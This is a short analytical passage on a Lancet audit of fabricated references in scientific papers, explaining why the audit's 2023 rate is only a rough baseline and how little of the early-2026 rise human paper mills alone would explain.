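The *Lancet* audit starts in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it has no baseline for how often people and paper mills invented references without language models. Its 2023 rate is a rough substitute, because many papers published that year were written before ChatGPT was in wide use. Even if people and paper mills invented all of the 2023 fabrications without language models and continued at the same rate, they would account for only about a tenth of the affected papers in early 2026. But paper mills may have grown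 since then, and they can use language models too.
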